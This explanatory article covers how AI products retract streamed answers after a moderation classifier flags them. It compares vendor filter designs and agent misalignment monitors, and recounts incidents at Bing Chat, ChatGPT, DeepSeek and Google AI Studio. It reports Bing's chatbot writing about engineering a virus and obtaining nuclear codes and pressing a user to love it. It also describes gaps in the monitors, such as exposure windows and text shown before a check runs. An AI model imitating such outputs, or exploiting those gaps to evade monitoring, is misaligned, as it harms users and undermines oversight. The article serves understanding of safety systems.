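# What should happen when a moderation layer retracts AI output a user has already seen

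## How can an answer be shown and then taken back?

Retraction in an AI product means withdrawing text that the user has already received. It happens because many chatbots and writing assistants display an answer while the model is still producing it, and a separate program checks the text at the same time or slightly later. By the time that program finds a policy violation, some of the offending text may already be on the screen. The product can then erase the text, replace it with another message, or instruct the receiving software to discard it.

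Engineers call the checking program a classifier. The classifiers and the rules for acting on their results form the moderation layer, which is separate from the model. Such a product usually involves two companies. The provider runs the model, and the developer builds an app on it and controls what the user sees. A provider that offers its own chatbot is also the developer.

### Why the text arrives before the verdict

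A language model writes in tokens, short units of text. By the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*, a token of English is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. The model produces tokens one after another, so a long answer takes a long time. Microsoft's *Performance and latency* gives the arithmetic:

total time = time to first token + (average time between tokens × number of tokens)

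Suppose a model takes half a second to produce the first token and 25 milliseconds for each later one. A 600-word answer is about 800 tokens, so it takes roughly 20 seconds. A product that waits for the full answer shows an empty box until then. Streaming sends the answer piece by piece as the model generates it, which cuts the empty wait to half a second. The last word arrives no sooner, as Microsoft points out, but the user can read in the meantime. OpenAI's *Latency optimization* ranks streaming as the single most effective way to make users wait less.

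Safety checks take up part of that same half second, and a check that delays the first word undermines the purpose of streaming. OpenAI's *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets* reports that its engineers set out in late 2025 to speed up their service, and that faster safety classifiers were among the changes that together cut the time to first token by close to 45%.

### What a classifier returns

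A classifier, usually a smaller model than the one it monitors, scores text. The one in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, such as harassment or violence, and a yes-or-no flag. A frame from a war film scores about 0.86 for violence. The moderation layer acts on that score only if it meets a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations but also stops more acceptable text (false positives). OpenAI advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions.

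That advice looks sound because accuracy varies so much by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment on a standard measure of how well the scores separate violations from acceptable text, where 1 is perfect.

A partial answer is harder to judge than a complete one. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, give the example of a reply that begins by saying what one would first need to synthesise a compound. It could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. They identify two mistakes that occur only with streaming: stopping an answer that would have stayed safe, and stopping one after the reader has seen the unsafe part. A classifier that waits for more evidence makes the first mistake less often and the second more often.

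In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) measured this difficulty by training classifiers on complete answers and then running them on answers that grew token by token. The largest classifier, with 7 billion parameters, correctly passed 93% of harmless answers when it read them whole but only 63% when it judged them as they grew, so it would have cut off more than a third of them. It also caught more of the harmful answers, 98% instead of 92%. One reason for the false alarms is that partial answers differ from the complete ones the classifier was trained on. Another is probably that each new token adds a chance of a false alarm.

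Training a classifier specifically on unfinished text can avoid the penalty. One of the same size that Li and colleagues trained this way passed 98% of harmless answers and caught 97% of harmful ones, on average after 18% of the tokens. The test answers came from the same collection as the training answers, though, so the classifier would likely be less accurate on real traffic.

Designers also choose how much evidence should trigger a stop. Li and colleagues count suspicious tokens and stop at a preset number. As they raised that number from one to ten, the share of stopped answers that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%. Lenin and colleagues stop an answer when a single token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70, and later tokens can't reverse the decision. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains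 its classifier to forecast how harmful the likely continuations are. This can stop an answer before it contains a harmful sentence, which is good for safety but awkward to explain to the reader.

### Where the check can sit

Suppose a wedding photographer asks an app how to photograph the first dance in a dark hall. The model answers, "Open the lens wide and raise the ISO. Have someone kill the lights behind the band. Then shoot the couple from the side as they turn. A small flash behind them will lift them off the background." The answer is harmless, but Lenin and colleagues list "kill the lights" and "shoot" in the photographer's sense among the phrases that can wrongly set off an output classifier. In this example, the provider's classifier flags the third sentence.

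In hold-back filtering, the check comes before release, so the photographer never sees that sentence. The strictest form, which is the default in OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, shows nothing until every check on the full answer has finished. A milder form, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls synchronous mode in *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, buffers and scans each piece of the answer before sending it on. The default interval between checks in AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) is 50 characters, about one of the photographer's sentences. The first two sentences would arrive in short bursts, and the third would be withheld. Checking in pieces brings back some of the half-answer problem, because a piece that looked fine can turn out to be the start of something unacceptable.

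Parallel filtering sends text immediately and checks it in the background. The photographer reads the third sentence, and perhaps the fourth, before the flag comes. The exposure window is the time, or the amount of text, between a violation's appearance and its withdrawal. Microsoft's *Content streaming* promises developers who choose this mode a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation. That is about 250 tokens, or six seconds of output at the speed assumed earlier, and five times the length of the photographer's whole answer.

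The last option is to check the answer after it is complete. Most open guard models worked only this way when the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduced a token-by-token alternative. OpenAI can return moderation scores along with a generated answer, but when the answer is streamed, the scores arrive only once the full output exists. By then the classifier can assess the whole answer, but the photographer has already read all four sentences.

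Faster machines will not close the gap entirely, because a classifier must still wait for enough words to tell a dangerous answer from a safe one. Lenin and colleagues' classifier takes about 24 milliseconds to score each new token, roughly the time a model needs to write the next one, so computation need not put it far behind the model.

### What can follow a late flag

A classifier returns a verdict, and the application determines what happens next. In a mid-stream stop, generation ends early and the text already shown stays. An erasure removes that text, and a replacement puts a message in its place. In a fallback, the system passes the request to another model, which answers instead.

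The table shows what happens to the photographer's answer in each ending. Every row except the first assumes parallel filtering and a flag that arrives just as the third sentence ends. The table describes the moment the exchange closes and doesn't cover how long anyone keeps the text afterwards.

| Ending | User's screen | Developer's program | Provider's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer held back | A notice | A signal that a filter blocked the answer | All four sentences and the verdict |
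| Mid-stream stop | Three sentences, then nothing | Three sentences and a stop signal | Three sentences and the verdict |
| Erasure | A blank space | A stop signal, and three sentences unless the program deletes them | Three sentences and the verdict |
| Replacement | "Sorry, I can't help with that." | The same as for erasure, plus the new message | Three sentences and the verdict |
| Fallback that continues the answer | Three sentences from one model and an ending from another | Both models' text, with a marker at the join | Both attempts and the verdict |

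If a check ran only after the answer was complete, it would leave four sentences where the lower rows have three, and a fallback would then have to start over.

The user's screen differs a great deal from row to row, but the provider's server does almost the same thing each time. The developer's program is what erases text from the display. The provider can send a signal, but it usually can't remove words from someone else's app. Microsoft therefore tells developers who use its parallel filter to write the code that removes displayed text. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, written for developers using its Claude Fable 5 model, likewise tells them to discard any partial output when a classifier ends an answer. If a developer never writes that code, an answer the provider meant to retract just stops partway, and the text already shown stays on the screen, whether it is the photographer's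 three useful sentences or something dangerous.

When a classifier cuts off a streamed answer and the developer has named a fallback model in advance, Anthropic has that model continue from the partial text, and everything the program has received remains valid. Without a fallback model, the developer is supposed to discard the partial text. Whether the text counts as withdrawn can therefore depend on whether another model continues it, not on its content. For a non-streaming request, the fallback model starts from scratch and the response omits the abandoned text, though the usage record still lists the tokens the first model used to generate it.

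### A block is not the model's refusal

Models also decline requests on their own. The words "I can't help with that" are then the model's own output, and a classifier may not have acted at all. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* separates the two cases by what the developer's program receives. A model's own refusal comes as ordinary text, while a classifier's intervention comes as a response with the stop reason "refusal". That term is misleading because the model may have been answering the request. The response also counts as successful, so a developer who monitors only error rates will miss it.

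OpenAI warns that a refusal may trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject, so a moderation layer can retract the refusal. Conversely, an answer can open with a refusal and then give the harmful procedure anyway. Lenin and colleagues label such an answer unsafe from the point where the procedure begins.

The screen can fail to show whether the model or a separate program withdrew an answer. If the app replaces the three sentences with "Sorry, I can't help with that", the photographer will reasonably conclude that the model retracted its advice, when in fact a separate program wrongly flagged the word "shoot".

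### Who has a stake in it

The photographer wants the answer or, failing that, a reason. The developer has its name on the app and receives the complaints. It may also be paying for text it has to discard, because Anthropic charges normal rates for text streamed before a classifier stops the response. The provider wants its policies to hold across thousands of apps it does not control, without revealing how its filter works to people who are probing it.

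An outside auditor reviewing the system later would want to know how often the classifier wrongly flags harmless text, for example by mistaking a photographer for an assassin, and couldn't find that out from blank screens. A court might need to establish which words a particular person read, and when.

The text may also name people who took no part in the conversation. If the third sentence had accused the hall's manager of stealing from his guests, he would want it off the screen at once, but he would need someone to have kept a copy if he later sued.

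## Which deployed systems do this, and how?

Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and NVIDIA offer developers software that can display an answer before checking it. Developers must opt in to this with Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, while NVIDIA's toolkit does it by default once a developer turns on streaming for checked answers. Anthropic's newer models have built-in classifiers that can block an answer before the first word or stop it partway through.

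The companies differ most in what they send the developer's program when a flag comes late. Some mark a stretch of text, some name a policy area, and others return only an error code. Because the program controls the screen, this signal limits what the program can do about words the user has already read.

### Microsoft's Asynchronous Filter

Azure OpenAI is Microsoft's cloud service for running OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes a default mode in which the service holds back the answer and releases it in pieces after checking each one. The filters rate hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. They block content rated medium or high unless the developer changes the setting.

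Microsoft calls its version of parallel filtering the Asynchronous Filter. The developer's program receives the text without verdicts, which arrive later in the same stream as separate messages that contain no text.

Every verdict carries three character offsets, counted from the start of the prompt. The start and end offsets mark the text the verdict applies to. The check offset marks how far the service has fully checked, and it never decreases. Text between the check offset and the end offset has had one verdict but may get another.

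Microsoft publishes a recording of a harmless exchange that begins with the question "What is color?" The first verdict on the answer has a check offset of 44, a start offset of 44 and an end offset of 198. The filters have passed the first 154 characters of the answer but could still revisit them. In the last verdict, the same three offsets are 506, 44 and 571. This verdict arrives after the marker for the end of the model's output, so a program that stops reading at that marker would miss any problem flagged later.

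In the second recording, someone asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude", and the song arrives token by token. One verdict then clears the text on hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and the next reports protected material and ends the stream. Both have a check offset of 65, a start offset of 65 and an end offset of 1,056. By then the program has received 991 characters, just under the limit of about 1,000 within which Microsoft guarantees its signal. In the default mode, the service would have caught the lyrics before sending them.

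This filter has to wait for text to accumulate, because it looks for sequences of tokens that also appear in an index of known works. Its flag covers all 991 characters, so the program can't use the offsets to find the line that matched, and the obvious choices are to erase everything or leave everything.

Locating the flagged text on the screen is also fiddly, because the service apparently adds 30 characters of its own to the prompt before it counts. "What is color?" has 14 characters, and its answer seems to begin at position 44. The lyrics request has 33 characters as typed, and its answer seems to begin at position 65. That gap is also 30 if each quotation mark around the song title counts twice, as it does in the format that programs use to send requests. A developer who subtracted only the length of the visible prompt would erase a stretch that starts and ends 30 characters too late.

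Developers have to erase flagged text themselves, so Microsoft advises them to watch the check offset, which shows how far the filter has checked. The faster mode also carries a legal risk, because Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against copyright claims over model output, may not cover text that the filter flags only after delivery.

The design dates from 2023. The colour recording is timestamped 24 August and the lyrics recording 10 November. On 15 November, Zarfati (2023), in *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*, presented the filter as a coming feature for "approved, trusted customers". Customers had to apply, and their use had to fit a list that included search, code generation and chat.

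Microsoft opened the filter to all customers in May 2024, according to its *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*. But a version of its main filtering page that covers o1-preview, a model Microsoft added that September, still lists the filter as a preview for approved customers. By April 2026, Microsoft listed it as generally available, though whoever sets it up needs permission to change filtering policies.

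Microsoft now largely advises developers on which filtering mode to use instead of requiring approval. It recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and suggests the Asynchronous Filter for internal developer tools and creative writing assistants. Developers can ignore this advice, and some will first learn of the setting as a fix for slow streaming. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for people who build AI apps, lists switching to the Asynchronous Filter among the fixes users have reported for text that arrives slowly and in big chunks, which is an effect of the default safety check.

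### Amazon, NVIDIA and the size of each piece

Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models, offers the same choice. Developers get the faster mode by setting `streamProcessingMode` to asynchronous. AWS then blocks only the text that comes after a flag, so the response stops partway through, and the text already shown stays on screen unless the developer adds a step to erase it.

The faster asynchronous mode also rules out masking, in which the filter replaces sensitive details such as a phone number with a placeholder, because AWS sends the text before the filter can make the replacement. If the photographer's answer had included the hall manager's private number, AWS could have delivered the advice with the number masked in synchronous mode, but in asynchronous mode the photographer might see the number before AWS could stop the answer.

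In synchronous mode, the size of each chunk determines how long the reader waits. The default interval for Bedrock agents is 50 characters. AWS documented this in January 2026 and notes that a larger interval means bigger chunks and fewer calls to the filter. Its example of a very short interval splits a greeting into "Hel", "lo, " and "I am", and a filter couldn't judge "Hel" on its own.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit lets developers put checks, called rails, around a model of their choice. With the defaults in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming*, tokens go to the user as the model writes them and also collect in a buffer. When the buffer holds 200 tokens, the output checks run on them. The toolkit carries over 50 tokens from the previous chunk so that a sentence crossing the boundary keeps its beginning.

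The `stream_first` setting, which is true by default, displays text before checking it. If a violation falls at the start of a chunk, almost 200 more tokens (about 800 characters, close to Microsoft's window) can appear before the check begins. The photographer's whole answer is about 50 tokens, so it would be on the screen before any check ran. The check also takes time, since it may itself be a language model. In its walkthrough, NVIDIA configures two models with 8 billion parameters each, one to check for unsafe content and one for straying off topic.

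A developer can show users text before it has been checked without meaning to. If output checks are in place but streamed checking is off, the toolkit returns an error when the program requests a stream. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the error message lists two remedies, turning on streamed checking or requesting the answer in one piece. Turning on streamed checking also applies the default for `stream_first`, so the text appears before the check.

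Streaming greatly shortens the wait for the first token. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports that 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o took an average of 0.55 seconds to produce a first token with streaming on and 3.68 seconds with it off. The test was small and can't be older than May 2024, when OpenAI launched the model. It also didn't include a program that checks each short piece of output before releasing it, so the 3.13-second difference doesn't measure the delay that checking first would add.

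A rough calculation gives a better idea of that price. Assume, as before, half a second to the first token and 25 milliseconds for each later one:

- A 200-token chunk takes about 5.5 seconds to fill, which is longer than NVIDIA's average wait for a complete answer.
- A 50-character piece takes about 0.8 seconds to fill.

In both cases, the check itself adds further delay. A developer who sets `stream_first` to false but keeps the 200-token chunks would get little or no benefit from streaming on short answers, and might conclude that checking first is too slow, when most of the delay would come from the chunk size. Smaller chunks require more checks, though. An 800-token answer needs four at NVIDIA's default size and about 64 at Amazon's.

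Developers run OpenAI's guardrails library in their own software. If they turn streaming on, the library finishes checking the user's question before the answer starts, then checks the answer as the text appears. OpenAI recommends streaming for low-risk uses where speed matters, and warns that violating content "may briefly appear before guardrails trigger".

### A stopped answer that counts as a success

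Along with the stop reason "refusal", Anthropic sends a category and a short explanation in plain English. There are five categories:

- cyber harm;
- biological harm;
- help with developing competing AI models;
- requests for the model to write out its internal reasoning;
- general harms, for anything else under the usage policy.

Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger every category except the one on internal reasoning, so a category identifies a suspected problem and doesn't establish that the user did something wrong. Anthropic tells developers to display the explanation but not to write software that depends on its wording, which Anthropic changes from time to time.

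Both fields are empty when a refusal fits no named category, and Anthropic describes this as normal and permanent. If its classifier misread the photographer's "shoot", the developer might receive the category "general harms" and a sentence to pass on to the user, or might receive nothing to explain why the output was removed.

Anthropic reports the policy area but, unlike Microsoft, gives no character positions. Positions matter less for Anthropic because it wants developers to discard the whole partial answer unless a fallback model continues it. When a fallback does take over, a marker at the join identifies both models and the category that caused the switch. Without a fallback, Anthropic reports the refusal only as the stream closes, sending the stop reason and the details together in one of the last messages.

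Anthropic had documented the signal by September 2025, using Claude Opus 4.1 as the example. The category for competing AI models relates to a safeguard that was invisible to users when Anthropic launched Fable 5. The safeguard was meant to stop the model from helping people develop frontier language models, and critics objected to its silent downgrades. Anthropic then continued to downgrade some requests but told users when it did. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had promised flagged requests would "visibly fall back" to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised to return a reason through its API, the interface that developers' programs use.

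Like Anthropic, Microsoft returns status code 200, which means success, when its filter stops an answer. The finish reason is then "content_filter". If the filter blocks the user's prompt instead, the program gets an error, code 400. If the filter is down or too slow, Microsoft completes the request without filtering and returns a 200 with a note that no filtering took place. A program therefore can't tell from the status code alone whether an answer passed the filter, was cut short, or was never filtered.

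A careful developer would also check the finish reason, but that may not be reliable either. Eley (2024) reported on Microsoft's support forum that answers under the Asynchronous Filter stopped short but were marked as finishing normally. This is one user's account of a custom filter, and the setup also involved Azure's search service, so the fault may have been elsewhere. If the report is right, the program could not have distinguished an answer the filter had stopped from one that was just short.

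Portkey, a gateway that passes requests between apps and AI models, leaves still more to the developer. When an answer streams, the gateway assembles the complete text, checks it and reports the results. Portkey calls these results "informational only" because the gateway won't block the answer, retry it or switch models in response to them. Apps don't receive the results by default, because a compatibility setting leaves them out.

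### Checks that depend on who is asking

OpenAI can change whether an individual user sees output before or after it is checked. It added this ability with GPT-5, released in August 2025, as part of a set of checks on hazardous requests. The checks currently lead to restrictions mainly for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. OpenAI recommends, but doesn't require, that developers attach to each request a safety identifier, a stable code that identifies one user without revealing their name.

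When a user's activity looks suspicious, OpenAI may delay the stream while it runs additional checks. The answer starts to appear if the checks pass; otherwise the request stops and the user sees none of it. OpenAI describes this as an initial, lower-consequence step. When it has high confidence of a violation, it blocks the user's identifier altogether, and says it currently can't unblock it.

Two people could therefore type the same question into the same app, and one would watch the answer appear while the other waited. OpenAI suggests showing a loading spinner during the delay. Most users keep the speed of streaming, and delayed users don't lose text they have already read. But OpenAI needs some reason for suspicion before it delays anyone, so it is likely to miss a first attempt that looks ordinary.

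OpenAI uses a cruder signal, an error code, for some customers of its cybersecurity models. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers models the company rates High or Critical for cyber risk, including GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. If suspicious traffic passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend access, and requests then fail with the code `cyber_policy`. For organisations with zero data retention, whose prompts and outputs OpenAI does not keep, it also acts on individual requests. In a streamed answer, that error can arrive after some text has reached the user.

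OpenAI probably does this because it has no stored traffic from these organisations to review later, so it must act while the request is running. The customers who asked for the most privacy are therefore the most likely to see an answer cut off partway. Some of those cut off will be doing nothing wrong, since OpenAI says the checks may occasionally flag legitimate security research and defensive work.

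OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a newer monitor for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. It looks for signs that an agent has misread its instructions, for example while transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. The sample alert is dated 25 August 2026. The monitor reviews the agent's reasoning and actions in the background, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. If the block takes effect before streaming begins, the program receives status code 403 and the error `misalignment_policy_violation`. After streaming begins, the error arrives within the stream, possibly after some output.

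Whether OpenAI can stop an agent depends partly on how the developer connects to OpenAI's systems. To block a conversation, OpenAI has to recognise that a new request continues it. It can do this with some types of connection, such as one that stays open between requests. With others, it still monitors and can alert the developer, but it doesn't automatically stop anything. This monitor doesn't cover requests made through the Chat Completions interface, although other safety checks do.

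A recorded stop doesn't confirm that the model stopped running. Each alert has a field called `request_paused`, and OpenAI explains that "true" means only that it registered the block successfully. Alerts to zero-retention customers also omit the reason.

### When the provider also owns the screen

A provider can decide both what the classifier blocks in its own chatbot and what the user sees afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 in the Claude apps, the app usually runs the request again on an Opus model. It shows a notice and labels the new answer with that model's name. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation until they edit the message or send it to another model.

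In Anthropic's API, by contrast, no second model answers a blocked question unless the developer sets one up. The same question can therefore produce an answer in Claude's own app and only a partial answer in another developer's. The classifiers also examine the files, web search results and stored memories that the model reads, so something the user never typed can trigger a block.

OpenAI lets some ChatGPT users resume a chat that its agent monitor has paused. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells users to open the findings and compare them with what they intended. If the agent's actions were safe and the option is available, they can let it continue. In other cases, such as on mobile or with zero data retention, OpenAI ends the chat without a detailed explanation, and the user can't resume it.

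In most of these designs, the developer decides what happens to text that has already arrived, even when the provider's classifier flags it. Providers keep full control when they hold the text back or own the app.

| Design | Can text appear before the check finishes? | Who decides what the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, default | No | Microsoft, within filter settings the developer can adjust |
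| Microsoft, Asynchronous Filter | Yes | The developer, once Microsoft has stopped the stream |
| Amazon Bedrock, synchronous | No | AWS, under the policies in the developer's guardrail |
| Amazon Bedrock, asynchronous | Yes | AWS for later pieces, the developer for those already sent |
| NVIDIA NeMo, default streaming | Yes | The developer, who also sets up the checks |
| OpenAI guardrails library, streaming on | Yes | The developer, who also runs the checks |
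| Portkey, streaming | Yes, the whole answer | The developer, if the app receives the results |
| Anthropic, through the API | Yes | The developer, under instructions to discard partial text unless a fallback continues it |
| Anthropic, in the Claude apps | Yes | Anthropic, though the user can turn off model switching |
| OpenAI, delayed streaming | No | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, mid-stream cyber error | Yes | OpenAI ends the answer, and the developer handles the text already shown |
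| OpenAI, agent monitor in ChatGPT | Yes | OpenAI, and sometimes the user, who can let the chat continue |

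## What happened when users saw answers disappear?

Between 2023 and 2026, users of Bing Chat, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Google AI Studio reported that answers vanished while they were reading them. In all four cases the company that ran the filter also ran the app, so no outside developer helped decide what stayed on the screen. The companies explained little, and the public record consists mostly of what users remembered, copied or filmed.

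People used much the same words whether an answer was retracted, stopped partway or refused before any text appeared. Each product has at least one clear report of a retraction, but some of the related complaints describe something else.

### Bing Chat and the list of destructive acts

On the evening of 14 February 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for the New York Times, spent two hours testing the chatbot that Microsoft had just added to its Bing search engine. Only a small group of testers had access. Roose asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the psyche that people hide, and kept pressing it to describe its darkest wishes.

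He described the result in his New York Times column, which The Irish Times also ran as *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it. Here's why* (2023). After one especially nosy question, Bing produced a message about engineering a deadly virus and persuading an engineer to hand over nuclear access codes. A generic error message immediately replaced it.

Roose also published a transcript of about 10,000 words, but the public knows the deleted text only from his descriptions. In one, quoted by Fox News, Bing writes a list of destructive acts, including hacking and spreading propaganda, and "Then, the message vanishes". That description doesn't mention a virus or nuclear codes, so Bing probably deleted at least two messages that night.

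The filter removed fantasies that Bing, as Roose pointed out, had no means of carrying out, but it left most of what disturbed him on the screen. He could still quote the lines about wanting to be free and alive. He could also quote from much of an hour of messages in which the chatbot declared its love, told him that he didn't love his wife, and pressed him to love it back.

Microsoft discussed the conversation but not the deletion. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that the chat was "part of the learning process" and that nobody could have discovered such things in a laboratory. He didn't know why the chatbot had written about dark wishes. In a statement to Fox News, Microsoft said that more than 70 percent of preview testers had given Bing's answers a thumbs up.

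In an interview with Thompson (2023), Roose said that Microsoft had since capped conversations at about 11 responses, lowered the cap to five, and begun to relax it. The chatbot had also stopped discussing its own rules. These changes made strange text less likely but didn't address what should happen once a user had read it.

Even the cause of the deletion is an inference, though a safe one. Roose wrote only that Microsoft's safety filter "appeared" to act. Microsoft's documentation of its Asynchronous Filter doesn't show whether it did, because it covers a different product.

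### The names ChatGPT couldn't produce

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT failed to answer the question "Who is David Mayer?" According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), ChatGPT stopped partway through its answer, retracted everything it had written and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response."

Other descriptions of the same fault differ. Willison (2024), in *3rd December 2024*, described output stopping with an error where the name should come, which sounds like a mid-stream stop. In the tests behind 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, typing one of the affected names anywhere in a prompt brought up an error and ended the chat, which may mean no answer had begun. All of these may be accurate, since the amount of text there is to erase depends on how early the name appears in the answer.

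In one test 404 Media described, asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left still produced the error. The prompt didn't contain the name in its normal spelling, so the filter was probably checking the model's output too.

The filter also seems to have been part of the ChatGPT apps and not of the model. Willison noted that OpenAI's API was unaffected. Meigo asked the company for an explanation in *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The discussion that followed includes a report that four OpenAI models produced the name without trouble through other interfaces.

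OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name" and that it had fixed the error. But this explanation covered only one name. A New York Times report, carried by Deccan Herald as *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, found that the names Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Brian Hood still made the chatbot fail after the fix. OpenAI said it didn't comment on individual cases.

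Outsiders disagreed about how much anyone knew about why ChatGPT blocked certain names. Benj Edwards, a reporter at Ars Technica, concluded that OpenAI had blocked the names of people who had complained of defamation. Hood, an Australian mayor, had taken legal action after ChatGPT falsely said that police had arrested him for bribery. Turley, a law professor, had complained that it invented a sexual harassment accusation against him. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* called Edwards's explanation the same speculation that everyone else was offering. Edwards replied in the comments that the filter was hard-coded and dated from April 2023, after a defamation settlement with Hood.

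The defamation theory fits Hood well and Turley fairly well, although Turley told 404 Media that he had never sued OpenAI and that the company had never contacted him. It doesn't obviously fit Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who said he hadn't asked OpenAI to exclude him. 404 Media also checked whether the cause was the New York Times' copyright lawsuit, which cites work by Turley and Zittrain. Other writers cited in the lawsuit had names that caused no error, which counts against that explanation.

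Users suggested two people who might be the David Mayer in question. One was David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, but he denied asking for removal, and ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild". The other was a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023. Because a Chechen militant had used his name as an alias, the historian had payments blocked and travel cancelled in his last years. OpenAI wouldn't say whether his case was connected to the fault.

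The blocks had existed for months before they became news. A user on OpenAI's forum pointed to a post about "David Faber" from four months earlier, and Zittrain told the New York Times that he had noticed the behaviour a while ago. The "David Mayer" case probably spread because the block had no obvious reason. Users came up with theories about the Rothschilds, and one forum member said that a message explaining the block would have prevented most of them. The users' posts and the reporters' tests are still available, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the case.

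### DeepSeek's change of subject

DeepSeek's retractions are better documented than Bing's or ChatGPT's because testers could reproduce them. DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store in January 2025. *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* (Meyer, 2025) reported that when a user asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, the chatbot began to describe the 1989 massacre, then deleted the answer and displayed "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." When asked about the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in China's Xinjiang region, it wrote paragraphs on human rights violations before retracting them in the same way.

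Others got the same result on other subjects. In Radio Free Asia's *What does DeepSeek say about the South China Sea?* (2025), DeepSeek answered that in 2016 a tribunal in The Hague had found no legal basis for China's claims, and the answer vanished almost at once. The German broadcaster DW saw an answer describing Taiwan as independent in practice disappear after a few seconds. When DW asked further questions in Chinese, DeepSeek ignored three out of four. Those were ordinary blocks rather than retractions, because no answer had appeared.

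The behaviour lasted at least into August. MRC Free Speech America's *CCP Censors AI Chabot DeepSeek* (2025) describes a long answer about a protest in China on 4 August. The answer covered the government's response and censorship, and was then replaced by the stock message from January. MRC is a partisan American media watchdog, and its article treats the chatbot as if it were confessing. But its researchers captured the text before it disappeared, and their description matches accounts from testers with different politics.

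The most systematic test is Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI*, from autumn 2025. The press freedom organisation put the same set of more than 100 prompts, on about 30 topics, to DeepSeek and two other Chinese chatbots, with accounts set to New York and to simplified Chinese. It found almost identical results when it asked in English, French or Japanese.

Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek to list China's Nobel laureates. Several scientists' names appeared, and then the whole answer vanished as the letters "Liu" came up. The organisation took these to be the start of the name of Liu Xiaobo, the writer and human rights defender who won the Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention in 2017. When it asked about Liu's life directly, none of the three chatbots gave any information. The difference makes sense because a filter can block a question that contains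 Liu's name before the model answers, but a request for a list of laureates gives it nothing to block until his name appears in the answer.

An answer comparing the leadership styles of Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin also appeared and then disappeared. Reporters Without Borders called it pre-written and attributed its removal to the mention of Xi. Both claims are plausible, but a tester can't confirm either from the screen.

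Retractions of this kind show that the hosted model could produce the answers and that something else removed them. Meyer also ran a small version of DeepSeek's R1 model on a laptop. It answered the questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs but returned a refusal when asked whether Xi had done anything bad. This is weaker evidence that the model behind the app could produce such answers, because the small version was a different model, built by adding R1's knowledge to an open-source one.

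DeepSeek didn't answer the organisation's questions about its moderation. Unlike the "David Mayer" block, these deletions were probably intentional. Chinese rules introduced in 2023 ban AI output that could incite subversion, threaten national security or harm the country's image, so a company that must obey them has a strong reason to completely remove an answer flagged after it has appeared on screen.

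### Google AI Studio's switch from stopping to erasing

Google AI Studio is a website where developers can try out Google's Gemini models, and many people also use it to write fiction. In March 2026, some of these writers reported on Google's developer forum that the site's filter had begun to erase answers it used to cut short. The first post in the longest discussion, *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, describes both behaviours.

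Before the change, the filter stopped generation partway through, and the text already shown stayed on screen. One user posted an example, a fantasy battle that runs for hundreds of words and breaks off mid-phrase at "fire spe…", with the warning "Content blocked" below it. The user then asked the model to continue from there. After the change, the same warning replaced the entire answer. Google had apparently switched from stopping answers partway through to retracting them, and users couldn't tell this from the wording of the warning.

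The thread began on about 11 March 2026, judging by comments in it. One participant dated the change to 10 or 11 March. Someone later noted that the discussion was almost 12 days old, at about the time others noticed new terms of service dated 23 March. A separate complaint from the same days, *New Censorship in Google AI Studio*, describes answers that appeared in full and vanished a second later.

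A Google employee soon replied that they had not seen the change and asked whether anyone had a screen recording. They described AI Studio as a place for developers to test models quickly, not a creative writing platform, and added that "in general it seems to be working as intended". The employee thought developers could still get the old behaviour through the API but wasn't sure how the safety change affected it.

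In a parallel thread, *Content blocked bug*, a Google representative was more definite, calling the change a "safety check related update" that blocks content that triggers a check. A later message there included a promise to collect the feedback and share it with the team. Both replies seem to date from 19 March or earlier, because a forum list reproduced under a post by Balinor shows the thread already had 24 replies by then. Google confirmed the update but didn't explain why text already on the screen should disappear, or say whether the old behaviour might return.

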